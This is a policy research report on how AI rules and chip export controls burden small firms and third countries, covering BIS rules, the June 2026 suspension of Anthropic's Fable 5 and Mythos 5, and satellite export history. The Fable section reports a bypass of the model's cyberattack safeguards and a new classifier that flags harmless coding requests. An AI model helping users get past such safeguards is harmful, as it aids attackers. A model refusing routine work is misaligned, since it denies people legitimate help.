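The medical device studies are most relevant to chip export licences and to bills that would require government testing before a developer releases a model. They have little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't make anyone wait. A start-up that spends $4 million a month would spend about $29 million during an extra wait of 7.2 months, the delay that pioneers faced in Stern's study. Stern's finding on guidelines suggests that, if Congress did require approval, officials could shorten the wait considerably by publishing what evidence they wanted.

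The GDPR is closest to the EU AI Act, which also has no revenue threshold. But the AI Act's stricter class covers only developers with large training runs, while the GDPR affected people who had built an app in their spare time. Besides adding paperwork, the GDPR restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which paid for many apps. Frontier AI laws mostly don't restrict how developers make money, so there is little reason to expect anything like a 47 per cent fall in new products.

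The threshold studies are the best guide to SB 53 and similar laws, though the incentive to stay small is probably weaker for AI companies. Suppose a safety framework costs $2 million a year and a company earns 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue would need another $20 million in revenue to cover the cost, which it would add in about a month if it were growing by 50 per cent a year. Few companies would give up that growth to avoid a safety framework.

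A compute threshold is easier to stay below. A developer that planned to train a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and probably lose very little performance. If many models are trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in the next few years, researchers could use Alvero, Ando and Xiao's approach to estimate what developers think the EU's rules cost.

The studies give good reason to think that requiring approval would hurt small AI firms more than large ones, and that size exemptions reduce the burden on the smallest firms. With an exemption, the burden may be heaviest for companies that have just outgrown it. Based on the GDPR studies, a costly rule with no exemption would probably reduce the number of new products, at least for a while.

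There are no figures on what a disclosure law costs a small AI developer, and the older rules can't be used to estimate them. Those rules all either required more than a published report or covered so many requirements that nobody can separate their costs. The medical device studies also don't show whether lighter rules would be safe for AI, because their best results come from products that doctors had used for decades.

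The largest gap is that no study here traced a cost from a firm that a law covered to one that it exempted. The complaints about bank examiners describe something similar, but no one has measured it. Johnson and colleagues came closest, because they observed customers under legal pressure choosing between suppliers, but the GDPR applied to the small suppliers as well as to Google.

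## How do US chip export rules reach firms and countries that are not their target?

BIS first aimed its AI chip controls at China and Macau, in October 2022. By November 2026 they covered shipments to about 45 countries, as well as any foreign data centre that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies. BIS widened them mostly because Chinese companies kept getting computing power through third countries. These companies could have chips diverted to them, rent time in foreign data centres, or have foreign factories make chips they had designed. National Law Review describes the November 2026 rule as closing all three routes. Much of the resulting paperwork falls on firms in those third countries.

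### From China to 43 countries

Under the October 2022 controls, a Vietnamese or Saudi company could generally still buy advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that over the following year BIS saw Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted items. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

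The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the countries covered by its chip export rules from existing groups in its rulebook, rather than picking them one by one for chip smuggling. Those groups covered national security in general, missile technology and arms embargoes, and BIS left out states that also belonged to either of two groups of closer partners. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but also Moldova, Mongolia and Laos. About half the countries listed were under no US arms embargo.

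For that half, BIS promised to presume approval when reviewing license applications, unless the buyer was a company from a restricted country. An Egyptian hospital that ordered a server with advanced chips could expect approval, but its supplier still had to apply for a license and wait for a decision.

The 2023 rule also extended controls to less powerful chips. BIS dropped a test based on how fast chips exchange data with each other and added one based on a chip's performance relative to its area. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping some of the chips near the limit.

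### The worldwide tiers that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips bound for any country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the rule's aims as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving access to foreign buyers who accepted security conditions.

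The AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). An exception to the licence requirement covered 18 allies and partners (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). These included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Others, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier with Brazil and India. Licence applications for arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

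In the middle tier, BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached a cap on its total imports. The rule set the cap at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. With the H100's TPP taken more exactly as 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A small-order exception would have protected small buyers. Sellers could ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient outside the arms-embargoed countries without a licence:

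26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

Small chip orders would not have counted toward a country's cap. The Biden White House said most chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

Operators of larger data centres could have applied for validated status, which would have let them import chips without a separate licence each time. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could have applied for universal status, which would have let them build almost anywhere. They would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American company with 100,000 controlled chips could have put up to 7,000 in Brazil. A Brazilian company could have applied only for national status,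 which would have covered specified places up to a specified scale.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025 and a few from January 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American partners and allies had protested against it. The caps therefore never limited imports, although some firms must have spent money preparing for them.

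The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that develop, produce or store the chips. It removed the small-order exception and the validated status for data centres.

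### Foundries have to know their designers

Another January 2025 rule dealt with Chinese companies that design their own chips. A foundry can't always tell from a circuit layout whether a chip will go into a data centre or a car, and the designer can lie about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips, which also binds packaging companies. The rule followed reports that chips a Taiwanese foundry had made for one customer had turned up in a Huawei product.

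A foundry could overcome the presumption if the designer was "approved" or "authorized". A designer applies to BIS for approval, and a committee of officials decides whether to put it on a public list. Authorized status was meant as a temporary substitute. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries had it automatically at first, but would later keep it only if they applied for approval. If a designer had neither status, the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

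Automatic status was due to end on 13 April 2026, but BIS moved the date to 31 December. BIS explained in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications. A designer that applies by the deadline may count as authorised for another 180 days. If BIS is still behind on applications in the summer of 2027, even a German or Japanese start-up that met the deadline could have neither automatic nor approved status.

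The extension also contains one of the few official estimates of the burden the chip rules impose. BIS expected 20 more approved designers and 385 more hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours for each designer. It also expected 75 more requests for advice, at half an hour each. These figures cover only the time spent completing and filing forms, not legal fees or the production a designer may lose while it waits. Those could matter far more than 19 hours of work to a start-up with one chip and one foundry.

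US agencies often have to analyse how a new rule will affect small firms. BIS did not do so for the extension, because the export control statute exempts it from the procedures that trigger the requirement. The government can therefore tighten chip rules without estimating the cost to small chip designers.

The November 2026 rule made a chip designer's status more important. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. There are also fewer ways to show that an advanced chip isn't controlled if its designer is from one of the listed country groups or from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Legal 500. BIS wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. But the rule presumes that a chip is controlled based on how it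 is manufactured, so a Malaysian company designing an advanced chip for cars could also find it harder to get that chip made.

The rules can treat a country's chip buyers and chip designers differently, as they do in Israel. Israel was not among the countries listed in October 2023 or the five added in 2026, so an Israeli data centre can generally import H100s without a destination-based licence. But an Israeli start-up that designs a competing chip can't become an authorised designer because, according to Holland & Knight, Israel is outside the eligible groups. Unless BIS has already approved the start-up, its Taiwanese foundry needs a licence to ship it the chips it designed.

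### Renting computing power becomes a licensing matter

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore apparently rent them in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is intended to stop this when the amount of computing is significant.

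A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in total to restricted-country companies. The country doesn't matter, and BIS decides case by case. The number of chips needed to reach the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s are below it and 758 are above it. The limits in the table measure different things: the two from 2025 counted chips delivered, while the one from 2026 counts computing supplied to restricted-country companies. The B200 column uses National Law Review's estimate of 36,000 TPP per chip.

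| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, cap for a middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,899 | 21,944 |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 747 |
| November 2026 rule, computing supplied to restricted-country companies | 12,000,000 | 757 | 333 |

As chips get faster, fewer of them will fit under the fixed limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough to exceed it. The limit is also much lower than BIS's earlier guidance suggested. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw less than 1 megawatt before cooling.

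The US government justifies the limit by saying that computing on this scale can train or run advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The limit is strict for training, since 757 H100s would take years to perform 10^26 operations. It makes more sense as a limit on running models, since a few hundred chips can serve a capable model to many users, and as a way to stop a company from renting a little computing power in each of many places.

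To prevent that kind of splitting, the rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if the link is only digital. An operator with two small sites has to work out whether they count as one, then measure what each restricted-country customer can use across both. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't clearly say whether separate customers count together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from a Thai operator, each uses about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they use 14.2 million. The operator can't tell from the rule whether its next delivery of chips needs a licence.

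The rule can also apply to customers that have no Chinese owners. BIS counts computing rented by any company that trains models for a restricted-country company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, and licenses its model to a Chinese retailer. The data centre may then need a licence because of the start-up's customer. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training models through foreign fronts, but the start-up may have to change its contracts or lose its supplier.

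The rule presumes that suppliers know of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't show how it checks its customers and their owners, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS included ownership because it expected Chinese companies to hide behind restructurings and spin-offs.

A data centre may need a new licence when its customers change, even if it bought its servers second-hand. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the licence requirement. Foreign products with a small share of American content are normally exempt, but not if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

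Data centres that already served restricted-country companies at this scale must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Applying by that date isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS didn't say what happens to an operator whose application is still pending then, and Legal 500 lists this among the unresolved questions. A large cloud company could move its Chinese customers elsewhere or do without them, but a small operator that depends on one Chinese tenant might have to end the contract before it knows whether it needed to.

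BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made. The exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images or software. It will mostly help data centres with large e-commerce and social media customers. However, Katten found an instruction in the rule's introduction for operators serving such systems to get a licence after 90 days anyway, so the exemption is not entirely reliable.

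### Five more countries and the Emirates

The same rule requires a licence for any advanced chip shipped to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of order size or use. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. National Law Review notes that after demand shifted from China to its neighbours, the four Asian countries regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies rank far lower. Some of those imports supplied computing to Chinese companies. That is a different problem from smuggling, and the new data-centre control already addresses it.

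BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, considering how well each country controls its own exports and how much it cooperates with BIS. A Thai company's chances therefore depend partly on its government's record, over which the company has little influence. In 2023 BIS promised Vietnam and Egypt a presumption of approval, so the five newcomers start with a less favourable policy than those countries did.

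A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under its rules on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give governments a reason to police domestic data centres at their own expense. BIS can also remove countries from the restricted list, as it did with Cambodia in February after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country (BIS, 2026).

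If a recipient in one of the five countries is exempt because it has an American headquarters or parent, the seller instead sends BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. The exemption presumably exists because the US government can investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, because deliveries to the American companies don't have to wait for a decision.

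The United Arab Emirates has separate terms under changes that BIS made in July 2026. Most shipments need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will grant one. Shipments don't need a licence if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies. The list lets BIS check a few large buyers once instead of reviewing each order. A start-up in Abu Dhabi that isn't on the list still depends on its supplier's licence application, though that application is more likely to be approved than one for a start-up in Kuala Lumpur. The new data-centre control also applies in the Emirates, including to listed companies.

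### Two orders for São Paulo

Suppose a Brazilian university and an American cloud company each order 64 H100s for delivery to São Paulo. Each order comes to

64 × 15,832 = 1,013,248 TPP

which is less than 4 per cent of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer receive each year without a licence.

The university's seller now needs a licence from BIS, which decides case by case. The small-order exception is gone, and the remaining exception for companies that develop, produce or store advanced chips doesn't cover a university using them for research. If the university later gives some of the servers to another Brazilian institution, it may need a separate licence.

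The American company's supplier needs no licence to ship to Brazil, but it must report the sale. The report for a shipment on 10 March 2027 is due on 1 April. A cloud company that buys chips in the United States and ships them to its own data centre abroad is the exporter, so it files the report itself.

| Rule | University's 64 chips | American cloud company's 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 controls | No licence based on destination | No licence based on destination |
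| Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | No licence, under the small-order exception | No licence, if its orders for the year stayed below 1,700 chips |
| November 2026 rule | Seller needs a licence | No licence based on destination; monthly report |

Both orders are also subject to the data-centre control. The university should pass, because with only 64 chips and no links to other sites it can't supply 12 million TPP to anyone. However, the law firms' summaries mention no minimum size below which a seller can skip the customer checks. If the American company's São Paulo site is linked to others that together rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the delivery of 64 chips needs a licence after all. WilmerHale notes that this control makes no exception for data centres run by American companies.

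The university could avoid the import licence by renting computing power from the American company's site in São Paulo. It would get access sooner, but it would depend on a foreign supplier's prices and terms and wouldn't own any equipment. This fits BIS's stated aim of promoting American technology abroad, though a Brazilian cloud company that has to wait for licences will see it as help for its competitors.

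For small buyers in the five countries, the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule would have been. The university loses the exception that would have covered its order. Most other countries are better off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. A Polish or Indian company now needs no licence based on destination, and a country's total imports are no longer capped. Large Brazilian buyers may gain too, since BIS could choose to approve more than 50,000 chips for the country.

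### Disputed authority and open comments

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. The statute behind the chip rules covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that it clearly lets BIS regulate foreign companies that rent out computing. BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that authority, but Congress hasn't passed it. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule. A small operator is unlikely to sue, because a lawsuit would be expensive and the operator would need BIS's goodwill for its next licence.

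BIS also tells companies to report themselves if they broke the 50 per cent test that it now reads into a 2023 control. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before any disclosure. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice now have to pay for legal help to decide whether to disclose.

Companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime. Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the 12 million TPP limit and how it adds up computing across sites, and Legal 500 suggests asking how BIS will judge applications. Holland & Knight's article and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), both published on 1 December, mention no amendment to the rule and describe no filed comments. After comments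 close, BIS will have 29 days to answer them before existing data centres must have licences.

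## What happened when export controls were applied to an AI model?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished AI models rather than to chips, and both American and foreign customers lost access.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos shared the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled them for every customer, and Fable remained unavailable until 1 July. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

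### The order and the terms of return

The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon gave officials a report on such a bypass on the evening of 11 June. According to a source at Anthropic, officials told the company at 1 p.m. the next day that it had 90 minutes to take the models down. The written order came at about 5:20 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

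Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic complied but argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

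Anthropic later tested older and rival models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that finding is right, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't get from other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had not publicly explained its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

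Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what changed before access returned. The company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
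- quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with other developers on a voluntary common standard

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Large developers can probably spare the staff to work with government testers, but smaller ones might struggle, and they will reach Mythos's 2026 level as training gets cheaper. Anthropic's October draft bill would prevent a similar order by leaving suspensions to a federal judge. According to The News International, the judge could act only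 on an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Why everyone lost access

The order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic says it disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

The government treated access by a foreign national inside the United States as a deemed export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, for example, would have been barred from using the model. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a payment card doesn't prove citizenship.

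Even good checks miss many people when a service is large. A service with 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign nationals, would still admit 600,000 foreign nationals if its checks caught 99 per cent of them. Each admission could count as a violation.

Anthropic also doesn't deal directly with everyone who uses its models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable both through its own service, Bedrock, and through a platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Google and Microsoft sold access too. Suppose an American software firm buys access through Bedrock and builds Fable into a scheduling tool for hospitals, and a nurse from the Philippines uses the tool to ask Fable a question. Anthropic has no contract with the nurse or the hospital, and even the software firm may not know the nurse's nationality.

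Loveless, an export lawyer, defends the breadth of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless presents the government's case that a sweeping suspension is the cautious choice if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. That argument is stronger if the suspension is short and the danger is specific to the model.

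### What a small company had to check

Companies that had built products on Fable had their own work to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in National Law Review, advised them to look beyond employees who logged in to Claude directly. Its advice amounts to a substantial list for a small firm:

- which internal tools, customer products, test systems and automated agents send requests to either model
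- whether an alias, a "latest model" setting or a fallback rule could still select one of them
- which employees, contractors and affiliates are foreign nationals and can reach the models, even indirectly
- whether a cloud platform or other supplier still routes requests to them
- whether a replacement model meets the firm's customer contracts, data rules and testing procedures
- whether the firm has recorded when access ended and what model it used instead

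A start-up with one product and two engineers might finish most of this in a day. A firm that buys several tools would have to wait for answers from its suppliers.

The questions about nationality mattered little while nobody could use the models. But if Anthropic had restored access only for Americans, each customer might have had to separate its staff by citizenship. The general outage spared firms with foreign staff that work, while firms with only American staff would have been better off with the partial restoration.

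### Evidence of losses

The clearest claim of financial harm comes from Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes software for lawyers, which sued the government on 23 June and asked a court to vacate the order. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to building and running its platform.

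TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion employed developers who worked remotely from Canada. The order would therefore have cut off access for part of this small American firm's development team even if Anthropic had managed to block only foreign nationals.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Fable had been public for only about three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, and Legion was still integrating it into its products. Few companies could have come to depend on it in that time. The lawsuit also gave Legion a reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, ending the immediate harm Legion had complained of.

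Companies could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, or to a model from another developer. There seem to be no public figures on how many switched, how much revenue they lost or whether they returned to Fable in July. There is also no clear record of how allied governments officially responded. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports one expert's prediction that the order would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region, but this is not evidence that any government or company changed supplier.

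The export control order lasted 18 days and applied to a model that was three days old, so it provides little evidence of what a longer ban on an established product would cost. A firm that had used a model for a year would have tuned its software to that model's behaviour and promised customers a certain quality.

The order has ended, but the new classifier still creates a cost for developers. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a small software company paying for Fable may sometimes get an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens. It chose strict safeguards before the order, and also began requiring that customer data be kept for 30 days, which could be a problem for a firm that has promised clients it will delete their files sooner.

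The order may also have made companies more cautious about relying on American models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico the administration's improvised approach was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These were large companies with an interest in predictable rules, so their complaints don't show what small firms or foreign buyers did.

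### Who gets access to restricted models

Developers had already restricted access to some models before the order. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos to a small group of industry partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has also limited some cyber features to approved users.

A developer can choose its partners by what they do and how well they protect the model, so it can admit a British bank and refuse an American company it doesn't trust. The June order instead divided users by nationality, which shut out allies as well as adversaries. Small firms usually struggle to get into partner programmes, because a developer can vet only so many applicants and has more reason to start with companies whose software millions of people use. But Anthropic's programme covered only Mythos, and a small firm in Kenya could still use Fable until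 the order.

The government then influenced who got access first:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government approves access for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Users worldwide; cloud platforms to follow | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

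Anthropic doesn't name the approved organisations or the countries of its foreign partners. A licence was no longer required on 30 June, but Anthropic said then that it was still coordinating with the government to expand Mythos access to more partners at home and abroad. A foreign company that wanted Mythos for its own security therefore had to wait longer than some American companies.

A limit that looks like a developer's own choice can also result from government pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A small customer left out of such a release cannot appeal, because no licence was refused.

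### Is using a model an export?

Commerce may not have had the power to issue the order. It used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

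Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis is weak. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. BIS had also advised earlier that cloud computing was outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

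The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering a program from its object code (the form a computer runs), which is also possible but difficult. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

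The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights themselves, through category 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights would have required a licence for any destination, with a presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners and a presumption of denial elsewhere, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the category excluded open-weight models and those trained with less computing, so most small developers' models would have been exempt.

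That control would probably have barred a cloud company from copying a closed frontier model to a server in Warsaw, because Poland wasn't among the 18 countries. A Polish start-up could probably still have used the model through a server in Ireland, because it would have received the model's answers and not its weights. The order against Anthropic would have blocked the start-up too.

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, along with most of the unenforced rule. The removal doesn't prevent another order like the one in June, because Commerce didn't rely on 4E091 for that order. Companies could at least plan for 4E091 because it was published, but Commerce can cut off access to a model in an evening by private letter.

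### China's proposed controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and would restrict exports of model weights and source code above certain performance thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the restrictions would apply to models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

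Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that used its own servers overseas could qualify for an automatic licence, but qualifying may be harder for a company that rents servers from a foreign cloud provider. Like American compute thresholds, the 2-trillion-parameter threshold could cover many more models over time. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

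The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for other open-source exports. Those provisions matter to small firms abroad because many could turn to Chinese open-weight models if they lost access to American ones. These firms may notice little change if the licences are quick and routine. But if officials delay licences for the strongest models, a start-up in São Paulo could depend on foreign governments' approval for both American models and their Chinese alternatives.

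Registration could apply more widely than licensing. A Shenzhen trade lawyer quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) says it would cover some cross-border licensing of intellectual property and changes in who owns or controls a technology. A foreign investor buying a small Chinese AI company might then have to register the deal even if the company never exports a model. China took comments on the draft until 15 November and planned to announce a final version afterwards.

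## What have export controls cost firms and countries outside the target?

The best measurements of these costs come from American exporters, including small satellite suppliers in the 2000s. As a share of their foreign sales, the small suppliers spent far more on compliance than large companies did. There is much less evidence on countries that import AI chips. The November 2026 chip rule is so new that most figures about its effects are forecasts.

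### Satellites under munitions rules

In the 1990s, a Chinese rocket failed while carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708. Engineers from two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed China's investigation of the failure. The US Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very probably led China to the real cause, and that the companies had needed a licence for this help. In 1999, after this and other breaches, the United States moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from Commerce Department rules to the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

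The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) is the fullest record of the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to 274 companies and business units in the space industry and received 202 usable replies. The assessment sorted respondents into prime contractors (which sell finished products such as satellites), subcontractors (which make major components), and lower-tier suppliers of simpler parts, materials and services.

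| | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Lower-tier suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with under $5 million in space sales | 15% | 26% | 49% |
| Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2006 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Range of that share, 2003–2006 | 0.9–1.5% | 1.9–3.1% | 6.2–8.0% |
| Foreign sales per export-control employee, 2006 | $16.6 million | $6.4 million | $1.3 million |

In 2006, lower-tier space suppliers spent seven times as much on export-control compliance as prime contractors did for each dollar of foreign sales. One would expect this if much of the cost is fixed. But exports were a small part of most firms' business. From 2003 to 2006, compliance cost the lower-tier suppliers about 0.4 per cent of all their space sales and the prime contractors about 0.09 per cent.

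These figures leave out firms that gave up on exporting. About half of the companies surveyed had no foreign sales. Most of those were small, and some had stayed out of foreign markets because of the controls. Sixteen per cent of all the companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

Delay appears to have cost companies more than compliance did. The State Department denied only about 1 per cent of applications. But the average time to approve a technical assistance agreement, which a company needed before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Companies said licensing problems, mainly long waits, had cost them $2.35 billion in sales over the four years, or about $588 million a year. That is 12 times the $49 million a year they spent on compliance. The lost profit would be much smaller than the lost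 sales. At an illustrative margin of 10 per cent, it would be about $59 million a year, not much more than the cost of compliance.

### How much market share did the controls cost?

American satellite makers lost market share after 1999, but the size of the loss depends on what one counts:

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
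| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Geosynchronous ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The second row exaggerates the decline because it includes the large groups of low-orbit satellites, such as Iridium, that American companies built in the late 1990s. That work was ending regardless of export controls. The third row is a fairer measure of competitiveness because it covers only the big satellites in high orbits that take one day to circle the Earth. It shows a fall of 10 percentage points.

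The controls may not have caused all of that. European governments were investing directly in their own commercial satellite makers, and many European buyers preferred European products. The US share of commercial rocket launches also fell from 40 to 20 per cent, which the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches. American firms also had a growing market at home, which may have made foreign contracts less attractive.

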